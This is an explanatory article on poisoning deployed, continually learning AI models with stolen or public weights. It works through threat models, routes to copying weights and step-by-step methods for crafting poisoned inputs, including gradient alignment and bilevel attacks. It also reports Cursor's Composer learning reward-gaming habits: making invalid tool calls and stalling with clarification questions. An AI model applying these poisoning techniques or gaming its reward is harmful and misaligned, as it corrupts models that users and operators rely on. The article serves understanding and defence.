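# Poisoning a deployed, continually learning AI model with the help of a stolen copy

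## What is a deployed adaptive model, and what does a thief who copies it hold?

An adaptive model is an AI model that keeps learning after its developer has put it into use. Developers train and test most AI models before release, then leave them unchanged until a new version replaces them. An adaptive model continues to learn from the inputs people send, or from the corrections and ratings they give. This is useful because conditions change after release. Spammers change their wording, camera lenses get dirty, and programmers start using software libraries that did not exist when the initial training ended.

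Learning from incoming data also gives outsiders some influence over what the model becomes. Someone who can send it data and holds a copy can work out in private what each input would do to the model, then pick the inputs that push it in a chosen direction. Researchers call this poisoning. A poisoned input is an input, label or rating that an attacker submits so that learning from it changes the model as the attacker wants.

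### Weights and a training step

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. The architecture is the layout of units and connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts weights among a model's parameters, the numbers it learns from data, and the two words are nearly interchangeable. A thief who takes both the architecture and the weights has a working model.

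Training sets the weights. A training program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a number that is larger when the output is worse. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Finally, it changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of these changes.

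A model with a single weight illustrates the procedure. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight of 2. For an input of 3 it outputs 6, but the right answer is 9. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves to 2.18, and the model's next output for the same input is 6.54, which is closer to 9. If someone had instead submitted the same input with the false answer 0, the gradient would have been 2 × 3 × (6 − 0) = 36, and the weight would have fallen to 1.64. Nothing in the calculation distinguishes a false answer from a correct one. To predict the new weight in advance, an attacker has to know the current weight, the loss function and the learning rate. Large models update billions of weights with the same kind of calculation.

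### Frozen models and adaptive ones

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes two versions of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the frozen version, the developers fix the weights, evaluators test the model, and users then work with that same model for months. In the adaptive version, the weights change when users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, so by month six nobody is using the model that passed the tests. Training a model on a sequence of data in this way, without starting from scratch, is called continual learning.

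Continual learning is difficult because a network keeps everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so training it on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Large language models (the text-producing models behind chatbots) still have it, according to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*.

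That is one reason why the big chatbots are mostly frozen between releases. Transformer points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. In the same month, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most capable models. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel complains that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data, the record of their models at work. He also gives the opposing view, that a model's weights may never need to change if it can hold six months of working notes in context at once. Some start-ups, including Engram, are betting that weights will need to change. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders describe a world of personal models that are always training.

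Working notes are a different thing from weights, and the difference matters for security. Many frozen chatbots appear to learn because the software around them stores facts about the user and puts them back in front of the model later. Retrieval-augmented generation does something similar with documents: the system looks up relevant text, from the web or a company database, and the model reads it while answering. In neither case do the weights move. An attacker can plant false text in a memory or a document store, and people do worry about that, but the operator can repair the damage by deleting the text. Once a harmful pattern is in the weights there is no single item to delete, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to remove it reliably by editing the parameters. (Going back to an earlier saved version is possible if the operator kept one, at the price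 of everything useful that the model has learned since.)

### Four update rules

The update rule computes new weights from the current weights and a new batch of data. Update rules differ considerably between adaptive models, and these differences determine what an attacker can use.

The simplest rule takes one training step after every example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write it as

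θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, xₜ is the newly arrived input, yₜ is its label (the supposed right answer), ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The calculation is the same as the one-weight version, but with a list of weights instead of a single number. This method suits spam and malware filters because spam and malware keep changing. Each example changes the weights immediately, before anyone has looked at it.

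Test-time adaptation updates a model without labels. When images differ from the training data, because of fog or a noisy sensor for example, the model is adjusted using the same images it has to classify. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, which uses the model's own confidence as its guide. It measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p that the model gives to each possible answer. With two possible answers, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 split has an entropy of about 0.06. Tent takes gradient steps that lower the entropy, which usually helps, but not always, because it makes the model more confident in whichever answer it already rates most likely.

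Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, describe adaptation in general as θₜ = A(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ), where the procedure A takes the previous weights and an unlabelled batch of inputs Bₜ and returns new weights. They compared a fixed image classifier with three adaptive versions of it on small photographs in ten classes, corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity. At the worst level, the fixed model classified 56.49% correctly on average, and Tent, one of the adaptive versions, classified 81.42% correctly. Tent changes only a small part of the model, the scale and shift settings of its normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network within a workable range. It also recomputes the averages that those layers use from each incoming batch. Recomputing the averages alone, with no gradient step, gave 79.56%. Each adaptive version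 did worse than the fixed model in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly where the damage was slight and there was little to correct. Because adaptation can make a model worse without an attacker, a drop in accuracy alone does not show that there has been an attack.

Periodic retraining updates the model less often. The operator collects data from use, trains a new version on it, and replaces the old version, which stays frozen until then. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that its 25 April update to ChatGPT, which had made the chatbot too flattering, had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Although those ratings were honest, the case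 shows that ordinary users' clicks can change the weights of a very widely used model and alter its manner.

Reinforcement learning from live use turns user behaviour into model updates much faster. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that score well more likely and outputs that score badly less likely. Here the score comes from what users do next, such as whether they keep the model's edit to their code. The coding company Cursor trains this way and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. To poison such a system, an attacker has to supply misleading user behaviour, because there are no labels to falsify.

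### Poisoning and evasion

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. It places poisoning in training and evasion in deployment. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, such as by doctoring a stop sign so that the model reads it as a speed limit sign.

Sorting attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment doesn't work for an adaptive model, because it trains while deployed. A single doctored picture can fool the model when it arrives and then shift the weights. Sorting by effect is more useful. Evasion fools a model and leaves it unchanged, so the harm stops with the doctored input. Poisoning changes the model, so it harms everyone who uses the model afterwards, including people whose inputs are clean. A stolen copy helps with both. A thief can use a copy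 of a frozen model to prepare evasion attacks, but users can poison a model only if it learns from them.

### The threat in four parts

The attacker needs a copy of the deployed model, a way to give the deployed model inputs it will learn from, knowledge of its update rule, and a goal.

A thief who copies a deployed adaptive model gets its weights as they stood on the day of the theft. The thief can run the copy, compute gradients on it, and practise updates on it as often as they like without the operator seeing anything, but none of this affects the live model, which keeps changing. NIST treats control of a model's parameters and control of some of its training data as separate capabilities. Outsiders sometimes have the first, chiefly in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in weight changes directly. The thief here does not, and has to act through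 inputs like any other user. Even so, NIST notes that access to parameters can be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify them.

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Knowledge of the current weights matters most for an adaptive model, so it makes sense to call attackers white-box if they know those weights, grey-box if they know only part of the system, such as the architecture and some earlier weights, and black-box if they see only outputs. By these definitions, a thief is white-box until the live model's next update and grey-box afterwards. After that update, the copy is a surrogate model, which the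 attacker uses in place of the live one, and its usefulness depends on how far the two have drifted apart.

The operator's system must also learn from what the attacker sends. Many services log inputs but never train on them, or train only on a filtered sample. Even when a service does train on inputs, the attacker may control only part of each example. Anti-malware companies accept suspicious files from anybody but label the files themselves, so an attacker can choose the file but not the label. NIST calls attacks under that restriction clean-label poisoning. The attacker may not control the timing either. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri study one attacker who knows the whole stream of data in advance and can insert examples anywhere in it, and another who knows only what has arrived so far and can insert examples only at fixed moments. A real thief is much more like the second, and would often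 know even less, since other users' inputs are normally private.

A thief who has the weights may not know the update rule. The stolen files need not reveal the learning rate, the batch size, which weights are allowed to change, or what filter is applied before the training step. In the one-weight example, a thief who knew the old weight exactly but guessed the learning rate wrong would have forecast the wrong new weight. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows all of this, including the filter. That is reasonable for testing defences, which shouldn't depend on secrecy, but success under that assumption isn't evidence that a thief with only a copy of the model would do as well.

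The attacker's crudest goal is general damage, making the model worse at everything. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri define one version of this as maximizing the total loss on other people's clean examples over the whole stream. Operators who watch accuracy will usually notice such damage. A targeted error is harder to spot because the attacker wants the model to get only one particular input, or a handful, wrong. NIST gives the example of industrial intrusion detectors, which plants often retrain on data from normal operation because sensor readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during normal operation can teach the detector to let a real attack through. An average over all inputs might well miss this error.

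An attacker can also try to make the model forget an earlier ability faster. With language models, the obvious worry is losing the effects of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. To use one, the attacker must first get the model to learn the trigger and later be able to put it in an input.

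The last goal is a lasting change in the model's general behavior that doesn't depend on a trigger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this might happen by accident. Users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, most of them have legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations the model gradually refuses less often. An attacker would try to cause the same change deliberately, using conversations chosen for their effect on the weights.

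## How could an attacker get the copy and reach the training data?

An attacker who wants to steer an adaptive model needs a copy of it and some influence over its training data. Both are much harder to get for some products than for others. The attacker would need a serious break-in to copy some models, but could download an early version of others for free.

### Routes to a copy

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* treats access to a model as a scale, and its *Full AI Model Access* entry defines the top of that scale as complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the class ontology (the list of categories into which the model sorts things). An attacker with this access may take the model away to prepare inputs and check an attack offline, where the operator will struggle to detect it.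 The definition fits a frozen model better than an adaptive one, whose parameters change after the theft.

The most direct route is to steal the exact weights from the operator's servers or a supplier's. The files can be very large. Cursor's coding model Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by Cursor's research team, which is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Copying the files once yields only one version of the model, but an intruder who stays inside the system can also take each new one.

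Frequent training gives thieves more opportunities, because new weights must be sent to the machines that run the model. While Cursor was training Composer 2, another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model for it and received new weights at sites in the United States and Europe after every training step. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals broke into Fireworks twice in October 2026, seven months after Cursor published its report. They took billing information, login secrets, datasets and other AI-related data. Greig does not say whether that included any customer's weights.

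Models that run on phones are easier to steal because the operator has already put the file on the user's device. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. About 41% of those did not protect the model at all. Of the protected apps they tried, the researchers extracted the model from 66%, using fairly unsophisticated methods. The models did jobs such as recognising faces, reading bank cards and detecting malware.

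A thief who extracts the model from an app gets the exact weights that came with it. If the model on someone else's phone has since learned from the phone's owner, the thief's copy is an earlier version of that model. If the operator does all the training centrally and sends out updates, the thief also gets a fresh copy with each update.

An attacker can also copy a model without access to its files. In the method described by MITRE's *Extract AI Model* entry, the attacker sends the model many queries, saves the answers, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that imitates it. AI developers use the term "distillation" for training on another model's output. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction that let them move reasoning traces between models. These traces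 are the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer, and moving them could make distillation cheaper.

Distillation copies a model's answers but not its weights, which seriously limits its use for planning a poisoning attack. Consider a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, 2 and 3, so that an input of 1 gives 6. An imitation with weights of 1 and 6 gives the same answer to every input. Each model then takes one training step on the same poisoned input, a 1 with the false answer 0, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The original's weights move to 1.64 and 2.76, and its output falls to about 4.53. The imitation's weights move to 0.28 and 5.88, and its output falls to about 1.65. An attacker who planned with the imitation would have expected a much bigger effect than they got, and could not have discovered the problem beforehand by comparing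 the two models' answers. In a large network, the imitation can even give the wrong direction for the change.

Very simple models are an exception. Logistic regression, a method that people have long used for spam filtering, computes a probability p from an input x by the rule

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the input, and b is one more weight. If the service returns exact probabilities, each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, so an attacker needs only as many well-chosen queries as there are unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang, Juels and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, recovered a model for recognising digits from Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries. If the model is adaptive, the attacker can repeat the queries after each update and keep the copy current.

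Researchers have recovered far less from large language models. Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that recovering the final layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. As in the two-weight example, they couldn't determine the layer's exact numbers, because different sets of numbers would have produced the same answers. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

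### When the weights are already public

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to steal a copy, because anyone can download the model that the deployed one is built on. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Composer 2.5 has the same base, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry gives the model's release date as January 2026 and links to its weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

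An operator probably can't count on keeping secret which base model it used. Cursor did not mention the base model when it launched Composer 2, but users worked it out, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), and a Cursor co-founder then called the omission "a miss". Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced.

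Cursor's models differ considerably from Kimi K2.5, though. Cursor first trained it further on a large amount of code, then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, changing all the weights. A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. On CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 knows the architecture and the starting weights, which makes them a grey-box attacker, but they don't have the data Cursor used to change those weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Cursor has not disclosed that data.

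Many products share a base model because training a large model from scratch is expensive. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* entry warns that systems relying on the same model share its vulnerabilities. An attacker who downloads one base model could therefore use it as a rough guide to many adaptive products built on it, though a copy of a product's current weights would be a better guide to that product.

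More such products are coming. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a start-up whose customers connect an open model to their work applications and let the platform retrain it automatically on data about how well it performs. One customer, Harvey, uses it to teach models the nuances of contract analysis. The base model may be public, but the training data comes from inside the customer's business, so an outsider would probably need an account there or a way to send documents to someone who has one.

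### How users' reactions change Cursor's models

Cursor has published an unusual amount about how its models learn from users, starting with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

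0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive when p is above 25%. Training for reward therefore teaches the model to stay silent when it is less likely than that to be right. The update follows the gradient of the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that action. E is the average over many cases. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more likely, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

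A user has some control over the state s, by choosing what code to work on, and over the reward R, by accepting or rejecting the model's output. But the model picks the action a, so an attacker has to wait for it to produce the desired behaviour before rewarding that behaviour.

They would also need enough of the reactions. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, so that the average reward is −0.05 and the model is learning to stop making it. If an attacker supplies a fraction f of the reactions and always accepts, the acceptance rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8f. That passes 25% once f is above 6.25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, so 6.25% of everything would be a preposterous number of fake reactions, but the share that counts is the share of reactions to that kind of suggestion, which might be rare. (Cursor's real reward is more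 complicated, so the percentage is only illustrative.)

Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks, learns on the same principle. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described one full cycle, which takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions, turns the responses into rewards, and calculates a change to all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

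Cursor releases new versions of Tab quickly because the gradient formula is only correct if the actions came from the model being trained. After an update, the reactions Cursor has already collected are to an older model, so it needs fresh data. Cursor had cut the time needed to release a version and gather that data to between one and a half and two hours. A thief's exact copy of such a model is therefore out of date the same day.

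The amount of data also makes the attack harder. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal from users is noisy and that they need large batches to see any progress. They compared versions of Composer 1.5, an earlier model, on different groups of users and found that live training had increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. If billions of tokens of honest feedback produce changes that small, a handful of fake accounts is unlikely to shift Composer's general behaviour. This reasoning applies less to a narrow behaviour that few honest users ever encounter.

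Any poisoned update would also have to pass the release tests. Cursor runs each new version on several sets of tests, including CursorBench, and looks for significant regressions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the CursorBench tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. Cursor also tests whether the model follows instructions and whether it leaves code alone when the user only asked a question. Together, these tests would probably stop an update that made Composer worse in general. A change that appears only in one unusual situation could pass unless a test happens to include that situation.

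### Two bad habits that nobody planted

Composer has already picked up unwanted behaviour from live training, with no attacker involved. It calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then started making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

This could happen under the formula because a failed attempt with a valid call received a negative reward, which made valid calls on that kind of task less likely. A broken call received no reward because Cursor discarded the example. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, making valid calls less likely leaves more probability for broken ones. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and giving them a negative reward.

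Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a question carried no penalty for bad code. This habit was harder to recognise as a fault than the first, presumably because asking for clarification is often the right thing to do. But nothing in the reward counteracted it, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

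These episodes show that unwanted behaviour can get into a widely used model through ordinary feedback. They also show that the weak points were in the reward and the data handling, which a thief would not find in the weights. A copy of Composer from that time would have contained the tendency to make broken calls but not the rule that produced it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a safeguard that simulated training lacks. Real users who are trying to get work done will complain if the model cheats, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. That seems right for accidents, but it is less reassuring about poisoning, because the attacker is one of the users and can pretend to be satisfied.

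### Who keeps use and training apart

Cursor's method is unusual. In September 2025, Jain wrote that most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google as examples of developers that keep the two stages separate. These companies retrain periodically and evaluate each new version before releasing it.

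This slows poisoning but doesn't rule it out. Feedback can still reach the next version, as users' ratings did in the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Usage data can also reach a large model in bulk. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says that the model, a joint project with SpaceXAI, was trained on data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data covering a wide range of user interactions. The slower schedule gives the operator months to filter the data and test the result. But it also helps a thief, because a copy of the released version stays exact until the next release, leaving the thief that long to plan.

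After Cursor published its account of live training, SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor had said in May that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Outsiders would have no starting weights to download for a model without a public base.

### Tay and the record of real incidents

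The best-known case of users corrupting a live AI system involved no theft. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised two days later and said that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. He did not describe the vulnerability.

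It isn't clear how much Tay learned from Twitter users, though people often say they taught it to be racist. Many of the offensive posts came from users telling it to repeat what they said, which a program can do without learning anything. Tay also produced some offensive replies of its own, but Lee did not explain in his apology whether users' messages had changed its weights or had only given it text to draw on. The incident is good evidence that a crowd with no inside knowledge can make a deployed chatbot behave terribly within hours, but it is weak evidence about poisoning in the sense of changing what a model has learned.

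Neither the Tay incident nor the Fireworks breaches combined stolen weights with poisoning of the live model. An operator might not recognise such an attack, because the poisoned feedback would come from ordinary-looking accounts and be mixed in with millions of genuine reactions.

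## How does the copy show which inputs will change the deployed model?

An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the operator's training step privately, see how an input would change the model, and adjust the input until it has the effect they want. Published attacks differ mainly in how many training steps ahead the attacker simulates and how much they know about other people's data.

### Practising an update on the copy

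Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write the update rule in a form that covers almost any adaptive model:

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ)

As before, θₜ is the current weights. The newly arrived input and its label make up zₜ, and F includes settings such as the learning rate.

The attacker's goal needs a formula too. Let G(θ) be a number that is small when a model with weights θ does what the attacker wants. For a targeted error, G could be the model's loss on one particular picture paired with the wrong label. For general damage, it could be minus the loss on ordinary examples. The best single poisoned input is then the z that makes

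G(F(θₜ, z))

as small as possible, among the inputs that the attacker can send and the operator's filter will accept.

Anyone who has θₜ and knows F can calculate this for any z. They run the training step on the copy, measure G, restore the copy and try another z. Blind trial and error is hopeless for a picture with thousands of pixels, though, so attackers differentiate instead. By the chain rule,

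dG/dz = ∇G(θₜ₊₁) · ∂F/∂z

∂F/∂z measures how much each part of the input changes each weight, and ∇G measures how much each weight affects the goal. Their product is the direction in which to alter the input.

The one-weight model from earlier makes this concrete. For an input of 3, a label y and a learning rate of 0.01, its update rule works out as

new weight = 0.82w + 0.06y

With w at 2, a label of 9 gives a new weight of 2.18 and a label of 0 gives 1.64, as before. Raising the label by 1 raises the new weight by 0.06. An attacker who wants the weight to be 1.5 solves 1.64 + 0.06y = 1.5 and submits a label of about −2.33. Nobody can solve the equivalent equation for a large network by algebra, but the software that computes gradients for training can also compute dG/dz. The attacker changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers G, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

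The formula also shows how poison wears off. If honest users keep sending inputs of 3, each later update multiplies the old weight by 0.82. Each unit of the attacker's label then contributes 0.049 to the weight after one more update, down from 0.06, and about 0.008 after ten. An attacker who wants a lasting change has to keep sending poisoned inputs or find ones that move the weights to values that honest data won't reverse.

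### A classifier small enough to work by hand

In the one-weight model, every input has some effect. But many real update rules leave the weights unchanged when the model already handles an input well, so whether a poisoned input has any effect depends on the current weights.

Take a spam filter that scores messages on two features. It has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and it treats a message as spam if the weighted sum of the features is positive. The label is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Only the product of label and features matters for training, so call that product z. The filter gets a message right when w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is positive. Its update rule is:

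- if w·z is at most 1, add 0.1z to w;
- otherwise, leave w alone.

The filter learns from messages that it gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. The operator also screens the training data, accepting an example only if its first feature agrees with the label (z₁ is at least 0.4) and the example isn't too extreme (the length of z is at most 1).

The weights start at (2, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the filter's output. The attacker wants w₂ to be negative, so that the filter treats a sign of spam as evidence that a message is legitimate. The table shows three candidate inputs, all of which pass the screening.

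| Input z | Weights before | w·z | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | (2, 0) | 1.6 | unchanged |
| (0.4, −0.9) | (2, 0) | 0.8 | (2.04, −0.09) |
| (0.4, −0.9) | (2.04, −0.09) | 0.897 | (2.08, −0.18) |
| (0.4, −0.9) | (2.08, −0.18) | 0.994 | (2.12, −0.27) |
| (0.4, −0.9) | (2.12, −0.27) | 1.091 | unchanged |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (2.12, −0.27) | 1.858 | unchanged |
| (0.4, −0.5) | (2.12, −0.27) | 0.983 | (2.16, −0.32) |

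Three copies of (0.4, −0.9) are enough to get spam past the filter. A spam message with features (0.1, 0.9) scored 0.2 at the start, so the filter caught it. After the three copies change the weights to (2.12, −0.27), the same message scores −0.031 and gets through.

Whether an input is useful as poison depends on the filter's weights when it arrives. The input (0.8, −0.6) has a negative second coordinate and passes the screening, but it never works because the filter already classifies it with a comfortable margin and so learns nothing from it. The input (0.4, −0.9) works three times, by which point the weights have moved far enough that the filter classifies it with a comfortable margin too. The weaker input (0.4, −0.5) does work at that point.

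A thief can predict the stall by replaying their own three inputs on the copy, but they can't replay other people's messages. If honest mail had moved the live weights to (2.12, −0.27) while the copy's were still (2, 0), the thief would use the copy to choose the input (0.4, −0.9), which wouldn't change the live model.

Differentiation also fails to help here, because small changes to (0.8, −0.6) have no effect on the weights. With dG/dz at zero, the attacker can't tell which direction to try and has to search more widely. The attacker also can't keep lowering w₂ indefinitely, since every input that passes the screening and changes the weights adds at least 0.04 to w₁. Once w₁ passes 2.5 with w₂ already negative, no input that passes the screening can lower w₂ further.

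*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows theoretically how much it helps an attacker to see the learner's current state in simple reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation, and the attacker alters the rewards it receives to teach it a bad habit. The paper compares an attacker who fixes the alterations in advance with one who looks at the agent's current table before each alteration. The time needed grows exponentially with the number of situations for the first attacker, but polynomially for the second. As an illustration of the two growth rates, 2²⁰ is about a million and 20² is 400. The result holds only if the attacker cares about few of the situations and can alter rewards by a large enough amount.

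An attacker can get some of this feedback without seeing any weights. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the learner repeatedly chooses between options, as a recommendation system does. The attacker alters the descriptions of the options, watches which one the learner picks, and uses the result to decide how to alter the next set. But this attacker intercepts the learner's data and can alter every description, which an ordinary user of a deployed model can't do.

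### Choosing one input at a time

The simplest strategy is greedy: at each step, send whatever input brings the next set of weights closest to the goal. For a model that learns by gradient descent, with loss ℓ and learning rate η, there is a handy approximation when the step is small:

G(θₜ₊₁) ≈ G(θₜ) − η ∇G(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

The attacker wants the last term to be large, which happens when the input's training gradient, ∇ℓ, points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal, ∇G. Learning from such an input moves the model towards the attacker's goal.

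In the spam filter, the goal is to make w₂ small, so ∇G is (0, 1). At the start, the input (0.4, −0.9) has a training gradient of (−0.4, 0.9). The dot product of the two gradients is 0.9, and multiplying it by the learning rate of 0.1 gives a predicted fall of 0.09 in w₂, which matches the table. The input (0.8, −0.6) has a training gradient of zero, so the predicted change is also zero.

This approximation is useful when the attacker can't adjust the input smoothly, as with text, where a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be darkened. The attacker can instead collect thousands of candidate texts, compute the product for each one on the copy, and send the texts that score highest. Both gradients depend on θₜ, so the accuracy of the ranking depends on how closely the copy matches the deployed model.

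A more elaborate calculation finds the most damaging direction outright. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a model that learns a sequence of tasks and pays a penalty for moving away from its previous weights, a common way to limit forgetting. Their attacker knows the model's current state and the current dataset, and adds noise e to that dataset. For noise that averages zero, the expected damage across all tasks so far is roughly the average of

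½ ‖ (L_ww + H)⁺ L_wZ e ‖²_P

The terms apply from right to left. L_wZ converts the noise into a change in the training gradient, and the bracketed term converts that into a change in the weights, which is smaller where the penalty H is strong. The subscript P means that weight changes count for more in directions where the tasks seen so far are sensitive to them.

Together these matrices stretch noise more in some directions than in others. Suppose they multiply noise in the first feature by 3 and noise in the second by 1. Damage is proportional to the square of the stretched noise, so a fixed budget used entirely on the first feature does nine times as much damage as the same budget used on the second. Splitting it evenly does five times as much. The most damaging choice is therefore to put the whole budget into the most stretched direction, the matrix's top singular vector, which standard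 linear algebra can find. Hu and Duan's formula is exact when the loss is at most quadratic and approximate otherwise. For a large network, the matrices are far too big to write out, so an attacker would need to approximate them too.

### When the operator trains on a whole batch of data

Operators who retrain periodically train for thousands of steps on a whole dataset, instead of taking one step per input. The attacker then faces one optimisation problem inside another:

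choose poisoned inputs Z to minimise G(θ\*), where θ\* is the result of training on the honest data plus Z

In this two-level, or bilevel, optimisation, the operator solves the inner problem by training the model, and the attacker solves the outer one. Because θ\* changes whenever the attacker changes Z, solving the outer problem exactly would require repeating the entire training run for every small adjustment.

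One solution is to treat training as if it lasted a single step. Jian and Yang (2026) did this in *DPOison-VL* with models that answer questions about pictures. In their experiments, the operator trains a public model on pairs of answers, each marked to show which answer is better. The attacker contributes some of these pairs. Their questions, answers and marks are all correct, and the attacker changes only the pixels of the pictures, by too little for a person to notice.

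In one task, Jian and Yang wanted the trained model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden while still recognising Biden. They computed the gradient of that goal at the public starting weights, then adjusted the pixels until the training gradient of the poisoned pairs lined up with it. They did this for a pool of candidates and kept the ones with the largest predicted effect. The victim then trained normally for many steps. Across their tasks, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with poisoned pairs making up 2% of the data.

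It is a little surprising that a one-step approximation works so well. This is probably partly because this kind of training changes a finished model fairly little, so the gradients at the start remain a decent guide. The attacker also has the exact weights that training starts from. A thief who copies a periodically retrained model just before the next round is in a similar position, if the operator starts that round from the same weights the thief copied.

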